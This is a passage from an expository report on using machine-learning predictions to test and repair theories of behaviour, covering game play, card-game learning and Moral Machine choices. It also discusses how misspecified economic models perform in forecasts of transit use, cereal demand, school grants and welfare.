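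People acted as if they were risk averse, so Fudenberg and Liang raised each payoff to a power α before averaging. They estimated α at 0.625. In the example, the averages become 9.3 for the riskier action and 9.7 for the safer one, so the model now predicts correctly. Adding this parameter raised the model's accuracy from 72% to 79%, slightly above that of the trees.

The improvement amounts to about six games, and the new term doesn't explain every case that inspired it. In the game that the published paper presents as typical, people preferred an action paying 47, 51 or 28 to one paying 43, 91 or 11. With α = 0.625, the formula still gives the riskier action a higher score, 10.6 against 10.3, and α would have to be below about 0.46 for the safer action to score higher. Risk aversion is also only one interpretation. Fudenberg and Liang note that standard expected utility can't easily explain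 risk aversion over such small stakes, and they mention imprecise perception of the payoffs as an alternative.

Cross-validation on the 86 games could not settle whether the new term was real, because the researchers had already looked at those games when they chose it. They therefore generated 200 games with random payoffs and recruited new players online. The original level-1 model was right in 87% of these games, the extended one in 92%, and the trees in 86%. The best-fitting α was now 0.41, so the form of the term generalized better than its value. Liang reports that the extended model also did well in later data from Külpmann and Kuzmics.

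### Games designed to break the model

At 92% accuracy, 200 random games produce only about 16 failures to learn from. Fudenberg and Liang therefore trained another set of trees to predict how often people would choose the extended model's action in each game. They generated random games and kept those in which the predicted share was at most one half, until they had 200. Forty people then played each game.

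The table gives the share of games in which each model predicted the most common action. (For the extended model in the designed games, the paper gives both 38% and 41%.)

| Model | Laboratory games | Random games | Designed games | All 486 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 72% | 87% | 36% | 63% |
| Level-1 with risk aversion | 79% | 92% | 41% | 68% |
| Decision trees | 77% | 86% | 73% | 74% |

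The trees' 73% accuracy shows that people were not choosing erratically in the designed games. The full ensemble was too complicated to interpret, but a tree with two questions was right in 62% of the games. Both questions were about a Nash equilibrium, where each player responds optimally to the other, that was better for both players than any other equilibrium. If a game had one, the tree predicted that people would play it.

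In one designed game, both players get 90, the best outcome for each, if both choose the first action. The second action has a slightly higher average payoff, 57.3 compared with 55, so the level-1 model predicts that people will choose it. But 72% of people chose the first action. They seem to have considered what the other player would want, and the level-1 model assumes that people don't do this.

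A rule that always predicts the best equilibrium was right in 65% of the designed games but only 56% of all games. Fudenberg and Liang therefore trained decision trees to choose between this rule and the extended level-1 model for each game. The combination was right in 79% of all games. At least one of the two models was right in 445 of the 486 games, so always choosing the better one would have given 92% accuracy.

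The difference in accuracy seems to come mainly from the games, not from online players reasoning differently from laboratory participants. When online players played the original laboratory games, the level-1 model was right in 68% of them, close to the original 72%. However, games selected to make a model fail can show that it fails somewhere, but not how often it would fail in ordinary life. Fudenberg and Liang say it is difficult to determine which games are the most economically relevant. The much larger random sample of Zhu and colleagues is better for estimating average performance, but it includes many observations of games that existing models already predict well.

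### Repeated play and the habit of switching

In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, the researchers could find the pattern by reading 14 payoff tables. This is harder when people play the same game many times, because any feature of earlier rounds might affect their choices. Hirasawa, Kandori and Matsushita (2022), in *Using Big Data and Machine Learning to Uncover How Players Choose Mixed Strategies*, studied a card game in which each player secretly picks K, 1, 2 or 3. The red player wins if both pick K or they pick two different numbers, and otherwise the black player wins. Both players do best by being unpredictable, and in equilibrium each plays K 40% of the time and each number 20%.

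The data came from 2,589 pairs of people, who each played 30 rounds as part of an online course. The standard theory was experience-weighted attraction (EWA), which scores each card on the payoffs it has earned and, to some extent, those it would have earned if played, with older rounds counting for less. The best learner was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. In the 2022 version of their paper, Hirasawa and colleagues found that EWA achieved 31% of the network's improvement over constant choice probabilities. In the 2025 revision, EWA was 28% complete for red players and 20% for black players, again with the network as the benchmark.

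The network reduced the log-loss for red players only slightly, from 1.360 to 1.331. But a black player who used its forecast to choose the best card in any single round would have lost that round only about 31% of the time, compared with the 42% of rounds that black players actually lost.

The network had more than 5,000 parameters, so the researchers looked for clues in two more readable learners trained on the same data. One was a decision tree. The other was a LASSO, a logit with a penalty that removes most of its candidate inputs, of which there were 2,448 here. Both showed that it mattered whether a player had been repeating or avoiding a card. Setting aside its other terms, the LASSO gives these effects on the score of card 1 for a red player:

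| Red player's recent choices | Effect on the score of card 1 | Odds of playing 1 again, relative to no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Played 1 in the last round | −0.44 | 0.65 times |
| Played 1 in the last two rounds | −0.24 | 0.79 times |
| Played 1 in the last three rounds | +0.40 | 1.49 times |

People usually switch away from the card they have just played, but someone who has played it three times in a row is more likely than usual to play it again. A model that adds up separate effects for each past round can't reproduce this reversal, and one such model was only about 30% complete.

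Hirasawa and colleagues therefore added terms for runs to EWA:

score of card = λ · attraction + Σ_τ ( a_τ · played_τ + b_τ · avoided_τ )

For τ from 1 to 4, played_τ is 1 if the player chose the card in each of the last τ rounds, and avoided_τ is 1 if the player chose it in none of them. The three number cards share one set of coefficients, and K has its own. A second version also lets players respond to their opponent's runs, and a third extends the runs to as many as 15 rounds. The table gives completeness for the original data and for more than 200 pairs whose results arrived later.

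| Model (parameters for red) | Red, original | Red, new | Black, original | Black, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWA (8) | 28% | 19% | 20% | −5% |
| With own runs (24) | 83% | 68% | 75% | 51% |
| With opponent's runs too (38) | 87% | 81% | 85% | 64% |
| With longer runs (126) | 96% | 87% | 93% | 76% |

The repaired models scored lower on the new data, as one would expect if the researchers had partly tailored them to the original data. But they kept most of their advantage, so the runs are a real pattern among people who take this course.

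The meaning of the runs is less certain. The models use the same parameters for everyone in a given role, so a run may indicate what kind of player someone is. If a few people play the same card almost every time, someone who plays it three times in a row is probably one of them. A term for runs would then improve predictions even if nobody's choice depended on their own run. Fitting the model to separate groups of players would help to distinguish whether runs influence choices or only indicate differences between players.

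Two models can also be equally accurate without having found the same pattern. Hirasawa and colleagues took the network's scores, removed what the best repaired model's scores could explain, and used the remainder to predict choices. Predictions from the remainder were still 15% complete for red players and 9% complete for black players, so the network had learned something that the repaired model lacked.

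Finding a repair this way takes a lot of data. With fewer than 200 pairs in the training data, the network predicted worse than the traditional models, and with 400 it was only slightly better. A typical laboratory experiment would not have revealed how much EWA was missing. But once the researchers had found the terms for runs, the repaired models also predicted well when trained on samples of the usual laboratory size.

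### Scientific regret minimisation

The cycle starts with a list of the theory's worst errors, but in a large dataset with few answers per problem, most of those errors can be noise. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose comparing the theory with the learner's predictions instead of with people's choices. Their idea is to judge a theory only on errors that a better model could have avoided.

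Suppose ten people answer each of three dilemmas. The table gives the percentage choosing one of the options.

| Dilemma | True share | Observed share | Learner | Theory | Observed minus theory | Learner minus theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40 | 68 | 72 | −32 | −4 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 53 | 72 | −12 | −19 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 33 | 35 | +5 | −2 |

An analyst who starts with the largest gap between theory and data will study dilemma A, where the theory is almost exactly right. When the true share is 70%, four or fewer people will choose the option in about 5% of samples of ten, so 10,000 dilemmas like A would produce nearly 500 false alarms. Starting with the largest gap between theory and learner would correctly lead the analyst to B.

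Write f for the true share, y for the observed share, g for the theory's prediction and h for the learner's. If σ² is the variance of the noise in y, the average squared gaps are

E(y − g)² = E(f − g)² + σ²

E(h − g)² = E(f − g)² + 2E(f − g)(h − f) + E(h − f)²

Agrawal and colleagues recommend using the learner when the last two terms of the second line add up to less than σ². With ten answers per dilemma and a true share of 70%, σ² is 0.021. If the learner is typically wrong by 4 percentage points and its errors are unrelated to the theory's, the two terms add up to only 0.0016. With 1,000 answers per dilemma, σ² falls to 0.00021, which is below 0.0016, so the observed shares are the better guide.

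The condition isn't sufficient, though. A learner that made exactly the same mistakes as the theory would meet it, but their predictions would never differ and the analyst would learn nothing. In practice f is unknown, so Agrawal and colleagues waited until the learner predicted better than the theory. By then the learner has probably found something new, but the two models may still share some mistakes.

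They applied the method to the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. They used about 15 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their theory was a logit model in which the value of saving a group is the sum of a utility for each member, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog. The group loses value if the car must swerve to save it or if its members are crossing illegally. This 22-parameter model predicted decisions better than a neural network when trained on small samples, but the network predicted better as the data grew.

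The theory's largest raw error shows why Agrawal and colleagues did not trust the data directly. In one dilemma, the car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the data, over 99% of 649 participants chose to kill the people. The theory predicted the opposite, and the network's prediction was fairly close to the theory's. The researchers treat this result as noise, but chance can't plausibly produce one so lopsided. A recording fault or an unusual group of respondents seems more likely, and in either case a psychologist would have gained nothing by building a new principle around this dilemma.

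Guided by the gaps between the theory and the network, the researchers added principles for how the two groups differ, for example in age or sex. These closed much of the gap in accuracy. The method also suggested three more specific effects, which they called criminal dehumanization, age of responsibility and asymmetric notions of responsibility. They confirmed all three in preregistered experiments. This is better evidence than a closer fit to the original data, because the network had only helped to choose the hypotheses and new participants could have contradicted them.

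### Searching for anomalies

Fudenberg and Liang designed games in which a model predicted play poorly, but they had already fixed the model's parameter, and another value might have worked. A set of choices that no parameter value can explain is a more decisive failure of the model. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) search for such sets, which they call anomalies.

The common ratio effect is an example. Many people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Expected utility can explain either choice alone, but no utility function can explain both. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, and that can't change which option has the higher expected utility.

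Liang describes the search as a game in which a falsifier proposes examples and the theory is fitted to them as well as possible. An algorithm changes the examples in small steps, in directions where the theory's predictions hardly change but people's behaviour changes a lot. In the common ratio example, the algorithm could lower both probabilities in proportion. Expected utility would still predict the same choice, but fewer people would make it, until most chose the other option.

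Applied to expected utility, the method recovered both the common ratio effect and the Allais paradox, a related violation in which people place special value on certainty. This is a useful check, because economists took decades to collect such examples by hand. The method also produced anomalies that nobody had documented. Mullainathan and Rambachan tested the generated examples on people, who did violate expected utility. This experiment was essential, because an algorithm looking for extreme cases may instead find cases where its own model of behaviour is wrong. Liang adds that researchers still need ways to group anomalies and explain why the theory fails in them.

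### Tiny networks and automated theory search

In all of these studies, a person still had to work out what the failures had in common. Using a network small enough to understand directly can make this easier. A recurrent network with a single unit summarises the past in one number, so a researcher can plot how each outcome changes that number. Under a simple learning rule with a learning rate of 0.2, a reward of 1 moves the value of an option from 0.5 to 0.6, and from 0.9 to 0.92. The plot of new value against old is a straight line with a slope of 0.8. If the network's plot has a different slope after losses than after wins, the researcher might add a second learning rate to the theory.

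On held-out games, Luo and colleagues' two-unit network achieved 57% of the best large network's improvement in pseudo-R² over the logistic model, although part of its gain came from information about who was choosing. A tiny network can therefore be a good compromise between accuracy and clarity, but researchers should compare it with a theory that uses the same inputs.

Other researchers use computers to write the theories. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* (Bartlett, Pirrone and colleagues, 2022) describes GEMS, a system that builds small programs out of mental operations such as putting an item into short-term memory or shifting attention. It compares each program's predictions with human data, keeps the best programs, and combines and alters them over many generations. It doesn't need large datasets, and it can combine ideas from areas that psychologists usually study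 separately. But researchers still choose the operations, so the system can't find a theory that needs an operation they left out.

Language models can write such programs without a fixed list of operations. In the lottery study by Fudenberg, Gao and You, the agent's completeness on held-out prices was only about one percentage point higher than that of two-parameter prospect theory, because the theory already left little room for improvement. Liang adds that language models learn from the existing literature, so their explanations may for now stay within what is already known. A better test would be a task where known theories are far from complete, such as the card game before anyone had published the terms for runs.

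People can also put a learner's patterns into words. Liang describes a study by Ludwig and Mullainathan of how judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial. An algorithm predicted these decisions from mugshots, and the researchers used it to create pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in their predicted chance of detention. They then asked people to describe the differences. The answers suggested that judges were more likely to release defendants who looked "well-groomed" or "heavy-faced".

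### How repairs go wrong

A researcher who looks through a learner's successes can usually think of several explanations for them. Suppose none of 20 candidate terms has a real effect, but each has an independent 5% chance of appearing to help. The chance that at least one appears to help is 64%. If the researcher picks the best one and tests only that term on fresh data, the chance that it appears to help again is 5%. The fourth step of the cycle therefore needs new observations, and the researcher should write down the term before collecting them.

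New data from the same source can't show whether a pattern is peculiar to that source. Hirasawa and colleagues' new pairs came from the same online course, where students played unsupervised and without pay, usually with someone they knew. Paid strangers in a laboratory might switch cards differently. Anyone using choices13k to repair a theory faces a similar problem, because its online participants seem to choose less attentively than people in laboratories. The learner might lead the researcher to add a term for guessing, which would pass tests on more choices13k data.

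Researchers can also keep adding terms until the theory rules out almost nothing. Standard penalties for complexity do little to prevent this when the dataset is large. The Akaike information criterion, for example, requires each new parameter to raise the total log-likelihood by at least one. With 15 million decisions, 3,000 extra parameters meet this requirement if together they improve the log-likelihood by an average of only 0.0002 per decision. In the Moral Machine data, the network scored better on this criterion than the 22-parameter theory.

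Liang recommends weighing how much a term adds to completeness against how much it reduces restrictiveness, which measures how much behaviour a theory rules out. Hirasawa and colleagues don't report restrictiveness, but the number of parameters is a rough guide to how much of it is lost. For red players in the new data, the first 16 extra parameters raised completeness by 49 percentage points, the next 14 by 13 points, and the last 88 by 6. Someone who wants to explain how people try to be unpredictable could reasonably stop after the first 30 extra parameters, though the network is the better choice for someone who only wants to win the card game.

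## Predicting policy effects and welfare with a model that may be wrong

In the early 1970s, planners in the San Francisco Bay Area needed to know how many commuters would use BART, a rapid transit system still under construction, so they had no BART trips on which to test a model. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. The forecast was based loosely on a gravity model, which predicts travel between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them.

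McFadden's team instead surveyed individual commuters and modelled the choices they were already making. A logit describes each option by attributes such as cost, walking distance and waiting time, so the team could describe BART as a new combination of these attributes and reuse the weights estimated from existing trips. In 1975, when the trains were running, the team interviewed the same people again.

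| Travel to work | Forecast share | Actual share | Forecast minus actual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The BART forecast was almost perfect, but McFadden admits that it was partly "right for the wrong reasons". The team overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. It also overestimated bus use. An official who used the model to decide how much parking to build at the stations would probably have built too little.

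One success is also weak evidence for a method. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), BART's own early forecast for 1975 was 258,500 riders, about twice the 131,400 who rode. The magazine adds that few later rail forecasts in other cities came close to actual ridership, although McFadden's models were available. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes Don Pickrell's 1989 study of ten federally funded American rail projects, in which forecast ridership exceeded actual ridership by an average of 65%. Cities competed for federal money partly on forecast ridership, so optimism may explain as much of the overestimation as bad modelling does. Mao and Zheng quote the economist James Heckman, who in 2000 called the empirical record of structural models "at best, mixed".

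### Same fit, different forecasts

A model can match every observed market share and still mispredict the effects of a price change. Suppose two soft cereals, A and B, each have 25% of a market, and a crunchy cereal, C, has 50%. A logit and a nested logit, each with a constant for every cereal, fit these shares exactly. If A's price rises and it loses 10 points of market share, the logit predicts that B gains 3.3 points and C gains 6.7, in proportion to their existing shares. A nested logit that treats soft cereals as close substitutes might predict 8 points for B and 2 for C.

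A regulator considering a merger between the makers of A and B needs to know which forecast is right. If most of A's lost customers switch to B, the merged firm would keep them and so have a strong reason to raise prices. The original shares are not enough to determine which forecast is right, so the analyst needs either data in which A's price changed for reasons unrelated to demand or an assumption in place of such data.

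Economists measure such switching with cross-price elasticities, the percentage change in one product's share when another's price rises by 1%. An own-price elasticity is the same measure for a rise in the product's own price.

### Market shares and elasticities for breakfast cereals

Fudenberg, Gao and You tested whether models that fit market shares well also get elasticities right. Real sales data don't directly show what the same shoppers would have bought at other prices, so they simulated demand, using a teaching dataset on 24 cereals as a guide. Each cereal had a price, a sugar content and a label for whether it was mushy. In each of 200 random demand systems, tastes varied between people, and a higher price always made a cereal less attractive.

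Each procedure received the market shares from 100 simulated markets and predicted the shares in 100 others. The researchers then changed each price slightly, recalculated the predictions and compared the implied elasticities with the true ones. The table gives squared errors divided by the squared errors of a baseline that assigns every cereal the same share and so implies no response to price.

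| Procedure | Market shares | Own-price elasticities | Cross-price elasticities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit (4 parameters) | 0.183 | 0.299 | 0.267 |
| Nested logit (6 parameters) | 0.173 | 0.409 | 0.392 |
| Mixed logit (14 parameters) | 0.140 | 0.310 | 0.416 |
| TabPFN | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.172 |
| Language-model agent | 0.026 | 0.082 | 0.106 |
| Language model without running code | 0.871 | 0.653 | 0.884 |

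The mixed logit's error in market shares was 23% smaller than the plain logit's, but its error in cross-price elasticities was 56% larger. Using 200 markets instead of 50 barely changed the scores of any of the three logits. A mixed logit with no variation in tastes is a plain logit, so parameter values with better cross-price elasticities must exist, but fitting the model to market shares doesn't find them. One likely reason is that true utility in the simulation is nonlinear in price and sugar, while all three logits make it linear. The mixed logit's extra parameters then improve the fit to market shares but distort substitution between products.

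The pretrained network TabPFN and the agent approximated shares and elasticities better than any of the logits. But with only 50 markets, TabPFN's cross-price error was larger than the plain logit's (0.332 compared with 0.268). In 83% of the simulated tasks, the agent's program was a kind of logit whose utility could depend flexibly on the attributes, so its success is better evidence for using a richer utility function than for abandoning choice models. The language model that could not run code did badly mainly because only one of its 200 programs successfully estimated parameters from the data.

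The simulation made the task easier for flexible learners, because its prices were unrelated to anything missing from their data. Real firms often charge more for products that people like for reasons the data do not record. On the survey data about wearable devices, TabPFN often failed to predict that demand would fall when a price rose.

On the real cereal data, the researchers could compare the models only on market shares, so the results don't show which model's elasticities are right. The three logits achieved about a sixth of TabPFN's improvement over the baseline, and the agent did slightly better than TabPFN. But the three logits had no constant for each product, so unlike TabPFN and the agent, they couldn't learn that a particular cereal sells well everywhere. In 23 of 25 fits, the agent chose an ordinary logit with these constants.

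### Forecasting a school grant in another country

A randomised experiment can test a policy forecast directly. In *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018) asked which Moroccan children should be eligible for a grant that families receive only if the child attends school. Each forecasting method could use data from a full experiment in Mexico and data on Moroccan families without grants. They then scored each method's recommendations using the results of a Moroccan experiment.

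They valued an extra year of school at about 1,000 dollars, and the grant cost 90 to 150 dollars a year, depending on the child's age. The government also pays for children who would have attended anyway. If g is the grant as a share of the value of a school year, the net benefit per eligible child, in school years, is

net benefit = (1 − g) · (enrolment with grant) − (enrolment without grant)

Among 11-year-old boys in Mexico, 96% enrolled with a grant and 93% without one. With g = 0.15, the net benefit is −0.11, because nearly all the money goes to families whose children would have enrolled anyway. Among 14-year-old boys, the rates were 74% and 60%, and the net benefit is +0.03.

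The simplest method applied the effect found in Mexico for each age and sex to Morocco. A random forest also used the child's schooling and family background. The other two methods were structural models of how parents weigh school against a child's wage, one with a fixed formula and one with a flexible component. The table compares each method's recommendation with that of the age-and-sex rule, which made about 13% of children eligible.

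| Recommendation | Share of children eligible | Net benefit relative to age-and-sex rule (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Structural model with fixed formula | 0.1% | −0.004 (0.008) |
| Random forest | 38% | −0.018 (0.009) |
| Structural model with flexible component | 45% | −0.046 (0.009) |
| Everyone eligible | 100% | −0.065 (0.010) |

Structural models did not consistently beat flexible learning here. The age-and-sex rule and the fixed-formula model did best and were statistically indistinguishable, although one would have paid for about one child in eight and the other for almost none. The grant was worth its cost for few children, if any. Gechter and colleagues suspect that the random forest learned quirks of the Mexican programme, a problem they call "contextual overfitting". The flexible structural model did worst, apparently because its regression was too volatile.

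The flexible structural model shows how theory can forecast the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. Suppose a family has 400 dollars of other income and the child could earn 100. With a grant of 30 for attending school, the family has 430 dollars if the child attends and 500 if the child works. A family with no grant, 430 dollars of other income and a child who could earn 70 faces the same two amounts. The theory therefore predicts that the first family, if offered the grant, will choose as the second does now. A random forest trained only on families without grants cannot learn this equivalence. But the method assumes that wages and income are unrelated to unmeasured enthusiasm for school.

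The comparison covers one pair of countries, and Gechter and colleagues call the results preliminary. Maeba (2022) made a different comparison that also favours local evidence. Maeba predicted the effect of conditional transfers in Morocco better with data on Moroccan transfers that were labelled as support for schooling but did not require attendance than with data on conditional transfers in Malawi.

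### What welfare calculations assume

A demand forecast shows how many people will stop taking the train when the fare rises. To work out how much worse off the rise leaves people, an analyst also has to assume something about how their choices relate to their interests. In a logit with cost coefficient β, the usual measure is consumer surplus per person, in dollars:

surplus = (1/|β|) · log Σ_j exp(V_j) + constant

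Suppose commuters split evenly between train and car, with both V equal to zero and β = −0.5 per dollar. If the train fare rises by 1 dollar, the train's V falls to −0.5 and its share falls to 38%. Surplus changes by 2 · [log(1 + 0.607) − log 2] = −0.44 dollars per commuter. The loss is less than a dollar because half of the commuters already drove, and some train riders avoid the full increase by switching to the car.

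The area under the demand curve between the two fares is also 44 cents. A neural network that correctly predicted demand at every fare in between would therefore give the same number if the analyst also assumed that people choose what is best for them and that their demand does not depend on income, two assumptions that accurate predictions cannot justify.

The formula also treats the random part of utility as real taste. If the city adds a second train that differs only in colour, and the model gives it V = 0, the calculated surplus rises by 2 · log(3/2) = 0.81 dollars per commuter, because the model treats the third option as another chance for people to find something they like. If the randomness comes from mistakes, or the two trains share the same unobserved qualities, the gain should be zero.

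This choice of interpretation can reverse the conclusion, even though both interpretations predict the same purchases. The prospect-theory person from the start of this report values a 10% chance of 100 dollars at 17.68 dollars, so they buy a raffle ticket offering that chance for 15 dollars. If probability weighting is part of what they want, banning the raffle costs them 2.68 dollars. If it is a misperception, and their considered preferences are expected utility with α = 0.8, the ticket is worth only 5.62 dollars to them and the ban saves them 9.38 dollars.

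McFadden attributes many departures from simple economic theory to mistakes in perception. He still expects forecasts based on self-interest to often be approximately right, because people learn rules that protect them from serious errors. This argument supports forecasts better than welfare estimates. We can predict that someone who buys a raffle ticket every week will buy another without knowing whether the purchase is a mistake, but we need to know that to judge whether it makes them better off.

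When several prices change, a flexible demand model can also give a welfare estimate that depends on the order in which the analyst changes them. Suppose a model predicts that a 1-dollar rise in the bus fare adds 6 train riders, but a 1-dollar rise in the train fare adds only 2 bus riders. Each service starts with 100 riders and loses 10 for each dollar added to its own fare. If both fares rise by a dollar and the analyst adds up the areas under the demand curves, the estimated loss to riders is 192 dollars when the train fare rises first and 196 dollars when the bus fare rises first. Utility maximisation without income effects rules this out, because it makes the two cross-effects equal. A flexible model that an analyst has shrunk towards theory need not have equal cross-effects, which is one reason it can lose the structural interpretation that welfare analysis needs.

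### Estimating the effect of a price that depends on demand

In most sales data, the price is endogenous, meaning it is related to unmeasured influences on demand. Economists therefore look for an instrument, something that shifts the price but affects demand in no other way. In *Structural Estimation Under Misspecification*, Andrews, Barahona and colleagues (2025) ask when using an instrument gives reliable answers even though the model is wrong. Their first condition is that the model be flexible enough to get the effects of the endogenous variable, here the price, approximately right.

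Estimates can be reliable even if the model is wrong about the controls (other measured influences, such as income), but this requires a property that Andrews, Barahona and colleagues call strong exclusion. Strong exclusion depends on having enough instruments that are unrelated to the controls.

They apply their advice to demand for beer, and a made-up example shows the reason for it. Suppose a tax in some states raises the price of beer by 10% and cuts sales by 20%, a true elasticity of −2. If the taxed states are richer, and the model understates the effect of their higher income on sales by 6 percentage points, the analyst attributes a fall of only 14% to the tax and estimates an elasticity of −1.4. If the tax is unrelated to income, the model's average error is the same in taxed and untaxed states, so it cancels out and the estimate is −2.

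Deaner (2019), in *Nonparametric Instrumental Variables Estimation Under Misspecification*, shows that if the demand curve can take almost any shape, even a tiny direct effect of the instrument on demand can cause a large bias. Restricting the curve makes the estimate less sensitive to this effect but adds bias if the restriction is false. Deaner proposes an estimator that minimises the worst-case bias, with error bounds that allow for some misspecification. A demand curve with a few sensible bends is probably a better starting point than either a straight line or an unrestricted curve.

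### How much a conclusion depends on one assumption

An analyst can also vary a doubtful assumption and see how much the answer changes. Suppose a railway plans to raise its fare from $4 to $5.20. The analyst assumes that half the passengers are flexible and have a 40% chance of leaving, while the rest have no alternative and will stay. The forecast is then a 20% loss of passengers and a 4% rise in revenue (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). The fare has never changed, so the data contain no evidence about the share of passengers who are flexible.

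If the true share of flexible passengers is s, its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the assumption is

D(s) = s · log(s/0.5) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/0.5)

| Flexible passengers | Divergence | Passengers lost | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.020 | 16% | +9.2% |
| 50% (assumed) | 0 | 20% | +4.0% |
| 57.7% | 0.012 | 23.1% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 24% | −1.2% |
| 70% | 0.082 | 28% | −6.4% |

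With a maximum divergence of 0.020, the change in revenue lies between −1.2% and +9.2%. The analyst can also report the smallest departure that overturns the recommendation, which is a divergence of 0.012, or 57.7% flexible passengers. This is more useful to the railway than a standard error, because managers may know whether 58% is plausible. The analyst should express the divergence as a share of passengers, since managers are unlikely to have a view about a divergence of 0.012.

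Chen (2025), in *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics*, does this for models in which people plan ahead. In one application, people in Britain, Germany and France decide whether to buy a car now or wait. Their decision depends on how they expect the value of buying to change. Researchers usually assume that each period's value is a linear function of the last period's value plus a random shock. Chen allows other processes within a given divergence of this one, provided they have the same long-run distribution and still match the features of the data used for estimation. The bounds are the lowest and highest results these processes give.

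Price elasticities changed by at most 15% from the original estimates. But the estimated consumer surplus from an extra 3,000-dollar subsidy for electric cars changed by up to 103% in Germany, compared with about 25% in Britain and France. The same model can therefore be fairly reliable for elasticities but very unreliable for welfare. Even the lowest estimate of the German surplus was 309 million dollars, so the conclusion that buyers gain still held, though this doesn't settle whether the gain justifies the cost to taxpayers.

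Bounds also help when the analyst doesn't know what share of potential customers bought nothing, which many demand models require. *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) shows that without this share, the data typically give only ranges for elasticities and markups. In a plain logit, a product's own-price elasticity is β · price · (1 − share), where share is the fraction of potential customers who buy it. If β · price = −2, the elasticity is −1.8 for a product with a 10% share and −1.0 for one with a 50% share. The same sales figures could fit either case, depending on how many people the analyst counts as potential customers.

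### Choosing an estimator with misspecification in mind

Bounds show how wrong an answer might be, but the analyst still has to choose an estimator. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, rank estimators by worst-case expected loss, after subtracting a larger penalty for less plausible departures from the model.

Suppose one estimator has an expected squared error of 1 if the model is right and 10 under a particular departure from it, while a more cautious estimator has errors of 3 and 5. The researcher subtracts a penalty from each estimator's error under the departure, scores the estimator by the larger of the result and its error under the model, and picks the one with the lower score. With a penalty of 6, the first estimator scores 4, the larger of 1 and 10 − 6, and the cautious one scores 3, so the researcher picks the cautious one. With a penalty of 8,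 the scores are 2 and 3, so the researcher picks the first. A smaller penalty expresses more worry about misspecification.

Under this criterion, with squared error and large samples, maximum likelihood remains optimal if the researcher places no constraints on how the model might be wrong, or assumes only that it is right about the averages of certain features of the data. If the researcher also trusts what the model implies about how those averages vary, the best estimator adds a linear correction to maximum likelihood.

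This counts against a common practice in economics of specifying a full model but fitting it only to a few trusted features of the data. Andrews, Li and Shang conclude that this is suboptimal unless the researcher is extremely averse to misspecification. Their result shows only that other estimators have no better guarantee than maximum likelihood under this criterion, and maximum likelihood may still be far from the truth. The target must also have a true value outside the model, as with econometric misspecification.

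### A checklist for policy forecasts

1. Name the quantity that the decision depends on, such as passengers lost or revenue. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio point out that policy effects and welfare usually make sense under much weaker assumptions than the ones researchers use to estimate them.
2. Find out whether the price or rule has varied in the data, over the relevant range and for reasons unrelated to demand. If it has not, write down the assumption that fills the gap.
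3. Look at the predicted responses of different groups and the substitution between options, as well as the total. An accurate total can hide errors that matter for a related decision, as with BART and station parking.
4. Ask how the method has performed on earlier policy changes that played no part in fitting it. Count the failures too, and check whether the forecaster benefits from a high or low number.
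5. Compare estimators that would agree if the model were correct. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio recommend that researchers explain what their chosen estimator measures when the model is wrong, and why they prefer it to the standard one.
6. Calculate how far the least certain assumption must move to reverse the decision, and put the answer in units that the decision-maker understands.
7. For a welfare claim, list which parts of behaviour count as preferences and which as mistakes, then repeat the calculation with the doubtful ones reclassified. If the sign changes, as it did for the raffle ticket, report both results.
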